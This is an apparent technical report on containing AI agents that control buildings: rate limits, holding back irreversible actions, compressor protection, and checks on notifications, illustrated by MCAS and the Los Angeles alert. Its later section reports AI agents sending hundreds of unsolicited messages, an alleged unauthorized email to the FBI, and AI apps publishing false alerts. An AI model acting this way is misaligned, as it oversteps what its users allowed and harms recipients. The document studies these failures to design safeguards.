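1. It checks that enough sensor readings are recent, for example within five seconds of the event that started the job.
2. It works out all the changes provisionally, without sending anything to the devices.
3. Once any earlier work that it relies on is final, it sends the commands and waits for acknowledgements.
4. If enough devices respond, it makes the new records final. Otherwise it restores the old records and runs a failure procedure, such as notifying the user.

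The developer decides how many devices must respond correctly before the system records a given state. The system should record a home as "secure" only if every door has locked, but one working siren is enough for it to record "alarm sounding".

Without failures, ten apps took on average 1.5 times as long as versions that ignored these problems. Part of the extra time came from delays in the cloud service. A failed command added a wait of 4 seconds for a switch or 10 seconds for the door lock, plus about 2 seconds to start the recovery. The 10-second limit is barely above the slowest response in 100 trials, so an even slower response would look like a failure, and the records would be wrong about whether the bolt had moved. Sengupta and colleagues recognize that a lost acknowledgement has the same effect, and suggest recording whichever state is safer to assume.

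Both projects injected their device failures artificially, so neither shows how often such failures happen in a real building.

### Holding back what can't be undone

Several transaction systems for AI agents appeared in 2026. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lets an agent work on a private copy of its files while messages and other external actions wait in an outbox. The system checks the whole task at the end. If the task passes, the system applies the changes to the real files and releases the outbox; otherwise, it discards both.

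Cordon stopped all 45 risky workflows in its main test, while adapters based on existing defences stopped 14. The tests covered problems such as leaked passwords and mass deletions. The researchers designed them so that catching these problems requires a view of the whole task, which favours Cordon. With every approval granted, tasks took 31 seconds on average instead of 26.

Undoing file changes took about 4 milliseconds, but an agent controlling a building has no private copy of a room in which to test a temperature. To see whether opening a damper improves the air, it has to open the real one. Once an action has left the outbox, Cordon can only record it or try to offset it with a new, compensating action, such as cancelling a booking.

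Atomix sorts actions by how fully they can be undone. Reversible actions run immediately, and the system compensates for them if the task fails. Irreversible actions wait until the rest of the task is complete. Mohammadi and colleagues include emails and physical actions in this group. In 500 trials where an email should not have gone out, Atomix sent none, while relying on compensation alone let 400 through. Atomix also sent all 500 legitimate emails in a parallel test.

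These results depend on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the email as reversible, 300 of the 500 unwanted emails went out. Treating every physical action as irreversible would be safe in this respect but slow, since the heating could stay off until an unrelated step had finished. For the office agent, a more detailed division might look like this:

| Action | Wait until the rest is ready? | Compensating action | What it can't undo |
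|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the heating by 2 °C | No | Release the agent's setting | Heat already used |
| Unlock the front door | Yes | Lock it again | Anyone already inside |
| Text the tenants | Yes | Send a correction | Anything they did after reading the first text |

For the heating, releasing the agent's BACnet slot is better than writing back the old temperature of 20 °C. If the manager has changed the schedule in the meantime, writing 20 °C would override the new setting, while releasing the slot lets it take effect.

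Holding actions back doesn't help when a task has two irreversible steps. Suppose the agent has to unlock the door and text the courier to come in. It must do one first, and the other may then fail. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that no software above the two services can prevent this unless the services support a joint commit. The designer can at least choose the order. Texting first risks leaving the courier outside a locked door, while unlocking first risks leaving the door unlocked for a courier who doesn't know to come in. Under the losses assumed earlier for the front door, the agent should send the text first.

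## How often should an agent be allowed to act?

A rate limit caps how many actions can take effect in a given period, so it limits a runaway loop even if nobody foresaw the cause. Idempotency keys and version checks don't stop a loop like the heating agent's, because every command in it is new and valid.

### The token bucket

A common way to limit a rate is the token bucket, which network engineers use to control data traffic. The gateway keeps a count of tokens and removes one for each action. It adds new tokens at a steady rate r until the bucket holds its maximum of b. *Token Bucket Rate Limiting*, a chapter of a networking textbook, explains that a full bucket allows a burst of b actions at once.

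The bucket starts any period of length t with at most b tokens and gains at most rt more, so at most b + rt actions can pass in that period. *Tspecs and Flowspecs*, part of a programming manual, gives the same bound for network data.

Suppose a heating zone has b = 3 and gains one token every ten minutes. The agent can then make at most 3 + 6 = 9 changes in an hour. An agent stuck in a loop that sends a command every five seconds would attempt 720. Its first three commands would pass within ten seconds, and after that one would pass every ten minutes.

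A simpler counter that allows nine changes per clock hour is weaker, since nine could pass at 9:59 and nine more at 10:00. The bucket allows at most nine changes in any hour, but that still permits 147 over a full day. Requiring each change to also take a token from a second bucket, which holds 12 tokens and gains one every two hours, would cut the daily maximum to 24.

Developers also limit how many steps an agent can take on one task. Jimenez found that a maximum of six works well with tens of devices. The limit stops a model from repeating a failing call forever, as some of the smaller models in Jimenez's tests did. But it doesn't limit the number of actions, because in each step Jimenez's agent writes a short program that calls the tools, and one program can change every thermostat in the building. The count also restarts with each new task, and a sensor reading outside the comfort range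 can start one.

### Why compressors need rest

Building engineers limited automatic commands long before AI agents existed, mainly to protect machinery such as the compressors in cooling systems and heat pumps. Each time a compressor starts, it draws a high current that heats the motor windings, and ACHR News' *The Benefits of Compressor Time Delay Relays* explains that rapid restarts may leave the windings no time to cool. Each start also carries oil out of the compressor, which then has to run long enough for the oil to return. Copeland (2024) warns that shorter cycles, such as those that hold the temperature within a very narrow range, cause progressive oil loss and damage. An agent told to keep a room at exactly 21 °C could easily produce such cycles.

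The usual protection is a minimum time on and a minimum time off. With five minutes of each, starts are at least ten minutes apart, so the compressor can start at most six times an hour. Actual values vary, as the figures in Trane's *Symbio Compressor Minimum Runtime*, Danfoss' *Scroll compressors, DSH090 to DSH600* (2021) and Bitzer's *Cycling rate and minimum running times* show:

| Equipment | Minimum time on | Minimum time off | Starts per hour |
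|---|---|---|---|
| Trane, cooling only | 3 min | 3 min | 10 (implied by the timers) |
| Trane, heat pump | 5 min | 3 min | 7.5 on average (implied) |
| Danfoss scroll compressors | 2 min | not stated | 12 at most |
| Bitzer, ordinary start | 5 min | not stated | 4 to 8 at most |
| Bitzer, with a frequency inverter | 5 min | not stated | 12 at most |

Copeland gives no general figure for starts per hour, because that depends on the rest of the system. It also sets no general minimum time off, so the designer has to look up both limits for the specific machine.

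Danfoss specifies 12 starts an hour as a maximum, not an average. A token bucket with a burst size of b = 3 and a refill rate of r = 12 an hour could exceed that limit by allowing 15 starts in one hour. With the same burst size, r must be no more than 9 an hour to stay within the limit.

These timers can also confuse an agent. If it turns off a Trane heat pump one minute after starting it, the compressor will keep running for another four minutes. An agent that mistakes this for a failure may send the command again or try something stronger. The read-back should report that the timer is delaying the command.

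### Deadbands, ramp limits and cooldowns

A deadband is a range in which the controller changes nothing. A thermostat might start the heating below 19.5 °C and stop it above 20.5 °C, so small fluctuations around 20 °C don't keep switching it on and off. A wider deadband means fewer starts but lets the temperature drift further.

A ramp limit caps how far a value can move in a given time. If a heating setpoint can rise by only 1 °C every ten minutes, a mistaken change from 20 °C to 28 °C takes 80 minutes to take full effect, and somebody may notice before then. The limit also delays correct changes, so going from 15 °C to 20 °C takes 50 minutes.

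A cooldown is a waiting period after a change. Guideline 36, a collection of standard control sequences from the American Society of Heating, Refrigerating and Air-Conditioning Engineers (ASHRAE), makes the wait depend on the difference between the room temperature and the new setpoint. In an addendum, ASHRAE (2024) sets the default wait before a zone can request more heating or cooling at 9 minutes per degree Celsius of difference, up to 30 minutes. For temperature alarms, the wait is 18 minutes per degree, up to two hours.

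The same rule would suit an agent. Suppose a room stays at 19 °C because a window is open, and the agent raises the setpoint by one degree every five minutes. The setpoint reaches 31 °C within the hour. With ASHRAE's delays between changes, the agent sets 20 °C at the start, 21 °C after 9 minutes, 22 °C after 27 and 23 °C after 54. The delay grows as the setpoint moves away from the room temperature, which is when the agent is most likely to be making a mistake. But the setpoint keeps rising, so the zone also needs an upper limit.

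### How Guideline 36 combines requests

A large building can have hundreds of zones that depend on one fan or boiler. Guideline 36 handles this with a method called trim and respond. Each zone sends requests to the fan's controller instead of commanding the fan directly. ASHRAE (2024) describes a request as a way to indicate a need to the equipment that supplies the zone. At regular intervals, the controller counts the requests and makes one limited change.

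For a supply fan, the setpoint is the air pressure in the duct, in pascals (Pa). These are the parameters, with the values from a worked example by ASHRAE (2019) and the 2024 defaults:

| Parameter | Meaning | 2019 example | 2024 default |
|---|---|---|---|
| SP0 | Initial setpoint | 120 Pa | 120 Pa |
| SPmin, SPmax | Lowest and highest setpoint | – | 25 Pa; set for each system |
| Td | Delay after the fan starts | 5 min | 10 min |
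| T | Time between changes | 2 min | 2 min |
| R | Current number of requests | varies | varies |
| I | Number of requests to ignore | 2 | 10% of zones |
| SPtrim | Change when demand is low | −10 Pa | −12 Pa |
| SPres | Change per request above I | +15 Pa | +15 Pa |
| SPres-max | Largest response in one step | +37 Pa | +32 Pa |

After each interval T, the controller applies one of two rules:

- If R ≤ I, it changes the setpoint by SPtrim, which saves energy.
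- If R > I, it changes the setpoint by (R − I) × SPres, but by no more than SPres-max.

The worked example runs like this:

| Time | Requests | Change | New setpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:02 | 1 | −10 | 110 Pa |
| 12:04 | 2 | −10 | 100 Pa |
| 12:06 | 3 | +15 | 115 Pa |
| 12:08 | 4 | +30 | 145 Pa |
| 12:10 | 6 | +37 (not +60) | 182 Pa |
| 12:12 | 3 | +15 | 197 Pa |
| 12:14 | 0 | −10 | 187 Pa |

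The logic also has a deadband. In the example, a zone starts counting as a request when its air damper is more than 95% open and stops when the damper is less than 85% open.

An agent could work within this scheme by submitting requests and letting the controller choose the setpoint. Fifty complaints on a hot morning would raise the pressure setpoint by at most 32 Pa every two minutes. The controller should count each zone once, or one tenant who complains ten times could outweigh the rest of the building. SPmax is still essential, because ten full responses in a row would add 320 Pa.

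The system responds only when requests exceed the number it is set to ignore. ASHRAE dropped the old default of 2 because designers seldom changed it, even in large systems where it wasted energy. Under the new default, a building with 200 zones ignores 20 requests, so up to 20 zones could be short of air without a response. For critical zones, ASHRAE sets the number to zero.

*AI-Optimized Building Controls*, a project at the US standards institute NIST, treats Guideline 36 as an appropriate baseline for testing AI control. That seems a sensible minimum for agents too. If an agent needs more setpoint changes than trim and respond to keep people equally comfortable, the extra changes probably just wear out equipment.

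### What to count

The gateway should count effects, such as compressor starts, zones changed and people contacted, as well as tool calls, because a single call can text two hundred tenants or change the setpoint in forty zones. Calls that only read a temperature change nothing, but they need a separate limit because, as Jimenez warns, an agent can overwhelm small devices with rapid requests.

Counting effects also avoids penalising harmless retries. If an agent resends a command with its original idempotency key, all the attempts should share one action token. Otherwise, retries after a few lost replies could use up the allowance and block the next new command.

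Limits for each device aren't enough either. With forty zones at nine changes an hour each, a faulty agent could still make 360 changes an hour. An overall bucket with 20 tokens and one refill a minute would cut that to 80. But with only the overall bucket, a loop in one zone could use every token and block changes in the other 39. Using both kinds of limit keeps a loop in one zone from blocking the others, and also limits an agent that makes the same mistake in every zone.

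The gateway should give each device one bucket that all agents share, because a compressor wears out just as fast if two agents take turns starting it. Messages likewise need a limit for each recipient, or a tenant could get a separate text from every agent in the building.

### What to do with the excess

When the bucket is empty, the gateway can drop the command, delay it, merge it with others or escalate it to a person.

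| Response | Works well for | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Drop | Routine adjustments that the agent will reconsider anyway | A wanted action never happens |
| Delay | Actions that are still useful later, such as a monthly report | The command is out of date when it runs |
| Merge | Successive setpoints for one zone | The combined command loses a step that mattered |
| Escalate | Rare or costly actions | The manager gets too many questions |

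Network software often delays excess traffic. The Linux traffic filter in Arch Linux's *TC(8)*, for example, queues excess packets up to a configured limit. Without such a limit, a queue for an agent in a loop would grow far too long. After one hour of the five-second loop, 711 commands would be waiting, and if the gateway ran one every ten minutes, the last would run almost five days later. A queue for building commands should be short, and the gateway should check that somebody still wants each command before running it.

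Merging works well for absolute setpoints, because only the latest value matters. If "set to 21 °C" and "set to 20 °C" are both waiting, the gateway can discard the first. It should not do the same with "unlock" and "lock", because the door has to stay unlocked long enough for the courier to enter. Jimenez merges notifications, combining sensor changes that happen together into one message.

The gateway should report everything it does to the agent. A reply such as "refused, next change possible at 14:20" gives the agent a reason to stop, whereas an agent that gets no reply may assume the request timed out and retry. Escalation also needs its own limit, so that a person receives one message saying that the third-floor heating has hit its limit instead of 711 separate approval requests.

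An empty bucket is a warning sign that a circuit breaker can act on. In software, a circuit breaker blocks all calls to a service after a set number of failures. Many versions allow a trial call after a pause and resume normal service if it succeeds. Suppose the gateway blocks the agent from a zone after ten refused commands in an hour and keeps the block in place until a person investigates. The five-second loop would trip the breaker after one minute, having made three changes.

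Danfoss has a similar rule for compressors. After a low-pressure shutdown, the compressor can restart automatically at most five times in 12 hours, and then somebody has to reset it by hand. A high-pressure shutdown needs a manual reset even the first time. A manual reset guarantees that a person looks at the problem, but the equipment may stay off all night if nobody is there.

### The first wrong action, and Boeing's MCAS

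A rate limit applies equally to right and wrong actions. If the agent unlocks the front door for a stranger at midnight, it probably hasn't used up its allowance, so the command passes. An agent that makes one wrong change a day will never reach the limit. Because the limit only bounds the number of mistakes, designers also need to bound how much harm each one can do and specify what has to happen before the next.

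Boeing's 737 MAX airliner is a well-documented case, though it involved conventional flight software and not an AI agent. A function called MCAS pushes the aircraft's nose down when its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, is too high. It does so by moving the horizontal stabiliser, a surface on the tail. False sensor readings triggered MCAS before two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, that killed 346 people. In its review of the aircraft, the US aviation regulator, FAA (2020), identified three faults in how MCAS issued commands:

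- MCAS relied on a single angle-of-attack sensor.
- If the false reading continued, MCAS reset whenever the pilots corrected the stabiliser and released the switch. Five seconds later it pushed the nose down again.
- Each command moved the stabiliser by a set amount, whatever its current position. Several in a row could move it so far that the pilots couldn't compensate with the control column alone.

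The five-second cooldown did not prevent the repeats because nothing had to improve before the next command. A longer cooldown would only have spaced the repeats further apart. The third fault is the familiar danger of repeating a relative command.

Boeing's redesign changed all three:

| Change | How it works |
|---|---|
| One activation per event | MCAS can activate again only after the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold |
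| Bounded authority | MCAS can move the stabiliser by at most 2.5° per event, and must stop while the pilots still have enough control |
| Two sensors compared | MCAS doesn't act on the readings if they differ by more than 5.5° |

MCAS now pauses if the pilots intervene, and afterwards it can use only what remains of its 2.5° allowance. The new reset rule makes the five-second wait unnecessary, so the software no longer has it.

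For the heating agent, the equivalent would be one boost per complaint, with a total limit of, say, 2 °C above the schedule. The agent could boost again only after the room had returned to its normal range or a person had made a new request. If the manager turned the heating down by hand, that would not permit another boost. If the room stays cold, this rule blocks a second boost that somebody may want, so the agent should report the problem instead.

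The FAA also required that safe flight after a stabiliser failure not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure. Designers of building agents could adopt the same test. An override button isn't adequate protection if the manager has to find it within a minute.

Comparing two sensors is harder to copy. The comparison can't show which sensor is right, so MCAS stays off when they disagree. That is tolerable because MCAS matters only in rare conditions, such as close to a stall. A heating agent that stopped whenever two sensors disagreed could let the pipes freeze. The FAA approved the redesign after extensive simulator and flight tests, but it assessed the changes as a package, so its approval doesn't show how much protection each one gives by itself.

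### Keeping capacity for emergencies

A limit that stops a loop can also delay an urgent burst of legitimate commands. Suppose forty zones need more heat on a freezing night, and the overall bucket holds 20 tokens and gains one a minute. The first twenty zones get heat immediately, but the fortieth waits 20 minutes. If a loop has already emptied the bucket, the fortieth waits 40 minutes.

The gateway can avoid this by keeping a separate bucket of tokens that only emergency commands can use. Forty tokens would be enough to command every zone once.

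The model shouldn't decide what counts as an emergency, because an agent in a loop may classify every command as urgent. A person's instruction or a fixed rule, such as a pipe temperature below 4 °C, is more reliable. Since the pipe sensor can fail too, emergency commands need their own limit, and the system should alert somebody whenever the agent sends one.

Some commands should bypass the limits. Trane lets immediate shutdowns, protective functions and test modes override its minimum running times, but ordinary temperature control is bound by them. The exception is narrow because, although a compressor stopped early may lose some oil, letting an agent restart it at will would remove the protection the timers provide. A fire alarm's commands should not pass through the agent's rate limiter at all.

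## How are wrong, repeated and excessive notifications prevented?

A rate limit lets the first command through, so it can't stop a single message to the wrong people, which can do all its harm at once. The gateway also has to check who will receive a notification, whether it is still true, and whether they have already received it before sending it. Even correct notifications become a problem when there are too many, because people stop reading them.

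### Why messages need stricter checks than setpoints

The office agent can't recall a text the way it can reverse a setpoint change, and people may act on a false message long before a correction arrives. In 2020, the Canadian province of Ontario sent a false alert about a nuclear power plant and took 108 minutes to send a correction, according to Rozdilsky and Baldasaro.

Deleting a false message doesn't correct it. In Firehouse's *AI-Powered Alert Apps Issue Inaccurate Incident Notifications in CO*, a police spokesperson in Boulder, Colorado, objected that when an app removes a false report, readers still don't know whether anything happened.

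False warnings also make later ones less effective. In a 2009 study of US tornadoes, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter found more deaths where a larger share of recent warnings had been false. A rise of one standard deviation in that share was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. The evidence for phone alerts is mostly testimony. The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts* (2026), a set of proposals from the US communications regulator, cites emergency managers who say that people ignore or switch off alerts after too many irrelevant ones. It also cites an association of emergency-communications officials, which says that poor targeting makes authorities less willing to send alerts. The effect is probably weaker for notices about water, but a tenant who has muted the building's number will also miss a warning about a gas leak.

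### The Los Angeles alert of January 2025

On January 9, 2025, while several large wildfires were burning, Los Angeles County issued an evacuation warning for the area around the Kenneth Fire, but it went to phones across the whole county, which has about 10 million residents. The text said that a warning had been issued "in your area", according to Campus Safety's *False Los Angeles Wildfire Evacuation Warnings Spark Panic* (2025). The county was using alerting software from Genasys, with no AI agent involved.

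The sequence, as told in Los Angeles County (2025), a letter to Congress, and in the Office of Congressman Robert Garcia's *Congressman Robert Garcia Releases Oversight Report* (2025), was roughly this:

1. County staff selected the correct zones and sent the alert at 3:56 p.m.
2. The software had to pass two things to the federal system that relays alerts to phone companies: the text, and a polygon marking the target area.
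3. The text arrived, but the polygon didn't.
4. Without a polygon, the alert covered the entire county. The software didn't warn the staff.
5. Staff cancelled the alert after 2 minutes and 47 seconds, and sent a correction about 20 minutes later.

The congressional report calls this a software failure. Genasys says it "wasn't a software failure" and blames a network disruption that kept the target area from registering in one channel. Nobody has reproduced the fault, so the reason the target area was missing remains uncertain. But the report seems right to call this a software failure, because networks lose data, especially during disasters, and the software responded to that loss by alerting everybody.

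Two days earlier, the same software had failed in the opposite way. County emails obtained by ABC News show that when staff selected several zones, the alert went to only one (Kofsky, 2025, *Newly released emails shed new light on emergency alerts confusion*). Staff had to send a separate alert for each zone.

### The echoes

Over the next few days, phones kept showing evacuation alerts even though the county had none active. "We didn't send anything out," one coordinator texted a colleague. Some of these "echo" alerts came from other authorities, which suggested a problem outside the county's software.

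The county's letter, dated April 1, passed on an early explanation that phone equipment had lost power with messages still in its memory and sent them when the power returned, although the county had since cancelled them. Six weeks later, the congressional report rejected this explanation, concluding that downed cell towers had not caused the duplicates. It attributed the duplicates to overloaded networks, alerts with long durations, and the lack of a unique identifier for each message.

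The FCC has since explained why the identifiers fail to prevent duplicates. A phone stores a record of the alerts it has shown and is supposed to suppress copies. But each phone company numbers alerts in its own way, so a phone that roams onto another network receives the same alert under a different number and displays it again. One company uses different numbers on each generation of its own network, which the FCC calls a potential source of some of the Los Angeles duplicates.

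These explanations call for different remedies. An expiry time stops a stored message from being delivered days later, but not a second copy that arrives while the alert is still valid. Detecting that duplicate requires both copies to have the same identifier. Neither remedy would have prevented the original county-wide alert, which was new and current but addressed to the wrong people.

### Refuse, warn or expire

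The gateway should refuse any message that has no target, tell the sender at once, and require an explicit choice such as "whole building" before it texts everyone. A database query with no filter usually returns every record, so without this check, a notice meant for forty tenants would go to all two hundred if the agent's call lost the condition "floor = 3".

According to CBS News' *Company behind incorrect evacuation alert in Los Angeles*, Genasys's first fix detects a missing target area and warns that the alert will go to the whole county, but the sender can still send it. Genasys later mentioned "fail-safes" that make sure the targeting data is "fully aligned" before anything goes out. These may block such an alert outright, but the company gives no details.

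A warning is better than a refusal when a message specifies its recipients but has unusually many of them, because sometimes the whole building does need a text. The gateway could ask for confirmation whenever a message would reach more than, say, twice as many people as the agent's usual notices, and include the numbers in the warning, such as "This will text 200 people. The third floor has 40." It should ask a person, because AI agents often notice a problem and carry on anyway.

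The check also has to come after the last step that could change the recipients. Los Angeles staff saw nothing wrong while drafting the alert, and learned of the error only when the alert reached the public. A gateway should count the recipients in the final request and compare that number with the number the sender intended. The same comparison would catch an alert that was meant for several zones but reaches only one.

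Refusing to send an alert with no target area delays the warning. People near the Kenneth Fire would have waited until staff noticed the refusal and sent the alert again. Phones use the opposite default for this reason. A phone with location services switched off can't tell whether it is inside the target area, so it shows the alert. This produces many irrelevant alerts. In tests with 37 emergency agencies in 2022, more than two-thirds of the phones capable of checking their own location showed an alert they should have suppressed, and the FCC thinks disabled location services explain at least some of this. The two defaults are compatible because a sender can usually supply a missing area within a minute, while a phone company has no practical way to ask ten million people for their locations.

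An expiry time prevents a delayed message from being delivered after it stops being useful. The sender sets the time, and the last system able to stop the message checks it against the clock. Cancellation is less dependable because the request may never reach a system that is offline. Text-message networks let senders set an expiry time, but ordinary email doesn't, so the gateway should avoid leaving urgent emails in a queue. Systems should also allow for small differences in timing. The FCC describes phones that stopped recognizing a 24-hour alert as a duplicate slightly too early and displayed it again, and asks whether networks should stop sending alerts five minutes before they expire.

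If all of these checks fail, specific wording can still limit the harm. "Water off on the third floor, Thursday 14:00 to 16:00" stays true even if it reaches the wrong phone or arrives an hour late. Whether "in your area" is true depends on who reads it, just as the effect of "raise by 2 °C" depends on the current setting. Los Angeles County has added the date and time to its templates. A US phone alert can hold at most 90 or 360 characters, which leaves little room for such details.

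### Fewer messages, and the delay each method adds

Software that sends alerts to engineers has long used standard ways to cut their number. Alertmanager, the open-source program that handles notifications for the monitoring system Prometheus, has typical default timings, and Gmail's "undo send" is a familiar example of a delay:

| Method | How it works | Delay added |
|---|---|---|
| Deduplication | Discards a copy of a message already delivered | Almost none |
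| Grouping | Combines related alerts into one message | 30 seconds for the first message, up to 5 minutes for additions (Alertmanager) |
| Repeat interval | Sends a reminder only if the problem persists | None for the first message, 4 hours between reminders (Alertmanager) |
| Undo | Holds a message so that the sender can cancel it | 5 to 30 seconds (Gmail) |
| Staged sending | Sends to a few people, pauses, then sends to the rest | The length of the pause |

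Deduplication depends on how the software recognises a copy. Equipment for US radio and television alerts compares the headers of two messages byte by byte, so it misses a duplicate if even one location code differs. Giving every copy of a notification the same identifier avoids this problem and also lets the software catch duplicates caused by retries. A real update, such as "the water will now be off until 18:00", should have a new identifier, or a new version number under the old one, so that the software doesn't filter it out.

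A network can repeat a message often without notifying anyone twice if phones can recognize the repeats by their identifier. The FCC asks whether phone companies should rebroadcast every active alert at least once a minute. Some companies now broadcast an alert only once, so a phone that is briefly out of range may never get it. Under the proposal, that phone would get the alert within about a minute of reconnecting, and phones that had already shown it would not show it again.

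Grouping helps most when one fault sets off many alarms. If the boiler fails and forty zones fall below their temperature limits over the next half hour, the manager gets forty messages without grouping. With Alertmanager's default timings and all the zones in one group, the manager gets at most seven, the first after 30 seconds and the others five minutes apart. However, the manager could miss a warning about a pipe near freezing in a long list of cold offices. Alarms that need a different response should have their own group, with no waiting time if they are urgent.

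A reminder every four hours is reasonable for a worn fan belt but not for a leak. Reminders also have to stop when someone takes charge of the problem. Otherwise, a manager who has already called the plumber gets 15 messages about a fault that lasts from Friday evening to Monday morning, about 60 hours.

An undo period only catches mistakes that the sender can see. Gmail's 30 seconds are enough to spot a wrong name in the address line, but in Los Angeles the draft looked right, so holding it for three minutes would probably have changed nothing. Staged sending can reveal that kind of error because some messages arrive before the rest are sent. The office agent could text the water notice to the manager and ten tenants, wait three minutes, and then text everyone else. The first batch could also be checked with a test phone registered to another floor, since a message arriving there would show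 that the notice was going to the wrong people.

The length of the pause should depend on how urgent the notification is. Genasys says its software cut the county's average time from an evacuation request to an alert from 40–60 minutes to 6. If the vendor's figure is right, a three-minute pause would raise that average to 9 minutes. A pause of that length is too long for a gas leak warning but does no harm to a water notice sent an hour ahead.

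### When nearly every alarm is false

Building managers receive far more notifications than tenants do. EEMUA 191, from an association of equipment users based in Britain, and ISA-18.2, from the International Society of Automation, give guidance on how many alarms one operator can handle. Both documents come from the process industries, such as refining and chemicals.

| Average alarm rate per operator | Guidance |
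|---|---|
| Up to 6 an hour | Very likely to be acceptable (both) |
| About 12 an hour | Manageable (EEMUA), the most that is manageable (ISA) |
| About 30 an hour | Likely to be too demanding (EEMUA) |
| More than 60 an hour | Very likely to be unacceptable (EEMUA) |

For bursts of alarms, EEMUA regards fewer than 10 in the ten minutes after a major upset as manageable and more than 100 as definitely excessive, while ISA treats more than 10 in ten minutes as an alarm flood. These limits are meant for a trained operator at a control desk. An office manager who is also showing a flat or dealing with a contractor can presumably handle fewer.

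ISA-18.2 also requires an alarm to indicate a condition that needs a timely response from the operator. Many building alarms don't meet that standard. Honeywell's technology chief told Lichtenberg that close to 90% to 95% of security and access-control alarms at Voyager, Nvidia's headquarters, were false, and that eight or nine people per shift were clearing them. Honeywell trained one of Nvidia's open models to sort real alarms from false ones, and says this cut unnecessary alerts by up to 90%.

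The two figures don't describe the same alarms. The share of false alarms is for access control, while the reduction is for alerts related to the building management system, and "up to" means that 90% is the best result rather than the average. But suppose both applied to one operator who gets 60 alarms an hour:

| | 90% false | 95% false |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms an hour | 6 | 3 |
| False alarms before filtering | 54 | 57 |
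| False alarms after a 90% cut | 5.4 | 5.7 |
| Total after filtering | 11.4 | 8.7 |
| Share still false | 47% | 66% |

The filter would greatly reduce the alarm rate, bringing it below ISA's maximum, but about half or more of the remaining alarms would still be false.

The table also assumes that the filter hides no real alarms, and Honeywell's published figures don't show whether that is true. Overall accuracy wouldn't show this either, because a filter that hid every alarm, including the real ones, would still be right 90% to 95% of the time at Voyager. If the filter in the 90% column hid one real alarm in a hundred, the operator would miss about three real alarms every two days.

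Operators can check whether Honeywell's filter hides real alarms by opening alarms it has classified and marking whether they agree. If they checked 3,000 randomly chosen hidden alarms and found no real ones, they could be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 hidden alarms was real. The filter in this example hides nearly 1,200 alarms a day, so even that result would leave room for about one missed alarm a day. That may be acceptable for propped-open doors, but fire alarms should bypass the filter.

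Honeywell hasn't published a comparison showing how much of the improvement needed AI. Deadbands, grouping alarms and deleting the ones nobody acts on also reduce the count, and an engineer can predict exactly what each method will hide. *Honeywell unveils AI tools to cut false fire alarms* (Sugue, 2026) reports that the company is extending the approach with the launch of EBI One, a control platform with AI alarm assistance. Honeywell built it on an older platform that runs in more than 30,000 buildings.

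### What AI systems have sent so far

Nobody seems to have systematically counted the cases of AI agents sending unwanted messages, but the documented anecdotes show that no single limit is enough to prevent such messages.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, gave the open-source agent OpenClaw access to Apple's iMessage in early 2026. Boyd says that it sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and also spammed random contacts, according to Bloomberg's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026). A longer version of the story in The Star, *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026), reports that OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, said the project was "simply not done yet" and meant for technically skilled users. Neither version explains why the agent sent so many messages. Whatever the cause, a token bucket for each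 recipient would have limited how many messages each person received. With a burst of three messages and one more an hour, Boyd and his wife could each have received at most 27 in a day.

The same limit would not have helped with AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents pursue open-ended goals. Willison recounts that the goal at Christmas 2025 was "Do random acts of kindness". The agents interpreted this as sending hundreds of unsolicited emails to famous programmers, according to AI Village's summary, quoted in It's FOSS's *F*** You! Co-Creator of Go Language is Rightly Furious*. After several recipients complained, the agents started building an opt-in system. If each person gets only one email, stopping the mailing requires a cap on new recipients or a rule that a person must approve each new recipient.

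Even one unauthorized email can be a problem. Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports a user's allegation, made in September 2026, that ChatGPT had used their Gmail account to write to the FBI without permission. The allegation is unconfirmed. A gateway that lets the office agent write only to current tenants, staff and approved contractors would block such an email, as well as the messages to Boyd's random contacts and the programmers.

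A list of recipients doesn't prevent false messages. Several apps now use AI to write alerts from emergency radio traffic and online posts, and send them to people who have signed up. Firehouse describes a Colorado case in which an app mistook a training exercise for a fire in a commercial building. CrimeRadar, one of these apps, reported an injured firefighter in Boulder after apparently mishearing "fire rider", the dispatchers' term for a firefighter who travels in an ambulance. Police in Ohio have also warned residents about CrimeRadar, and similar errors have surfaced in Oregon and Tennessee, according to KBIA (2025).

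An alert on the neighbourhood app Nextdoor reported an active shooter at a federal building in Boulder because the AI had picked up an old online post. An expiry rule, which checks the date of incoming information before the system treats it as news, would probably have prevented the alert. The office agent needs the same rule, or a month-old email about a burst pipe could set off a new warning.

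Human review catches more kinds of error, but it prevents wrong alerts only if it happens before they are sent. 404 Media's *Citizen Is Using AI to Generate Crime Alerts With No Human Review* reports, citing sources, that AI wrote and published alerts on Citizen, a crime-alert app, and staff added context or removed private details afterwards. In one alert, "motor vehicle accident" had become "murder vehicle accident". Nextdoor has since added extra verification for alerts about incidents such as mass shootings and wildfires. This delays the alerts that would do the most harm if they were false, but a true wildfire alert is also the one where a delay is most harmful.

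## When is doing nothing the dangerous choice?

Doing nothing is dangerous when missing a needed action is far worse than taking a needless one. If we reverse the front door's values, so that a needed action is worth 99 and a needless one is worth −1, the agent should act when the probability that the action is needed exceeds 0.01, rather than 0.99. An agent that estimates a 5% chance of a pipe freezing should turn on the heating, because the expected value is 0.05 × 99 − 0.95 × 1 = 4, compared with 0 for leaving it off.

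An agent that follows this rule will often act needlessly. In 100 cases where the probability of losing a pipe is exactly 0.01, it would heat needlessly 99 times, at a total cost of 99, and save one pipe worth 99. That is tolerable only if needless actions really are cheap.

### Frost, leaks and smoke

Some air-handling units, which heat or cool air and blow it through a building, draw in only outdoor air. Their coils can freeze, burst and flood the building, according to NIH's *Heating and Cooling Coil Freeze Protection Design for 100% Outside Air AHUs* (2023), guidance for US government laboratories. A switch called a freeze stat typically trips when the air inside the unit falls to about 3 °C. It shuts down the unit and starts a pump that keeps water moving through the coil. According to HPAC Engineering's *Freezestat Control Methods Protect Coils*, the switch also stops the supply fan,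 closes the outside-air dampers and opens the heating valves.

The right response to frost turns some parts off and others on. An agent that switched everything off would stop the pump too, and standing water freezes sooner than moving water. A needless trip also has a drawback, because the unit stays off until somebody resets it by hand.

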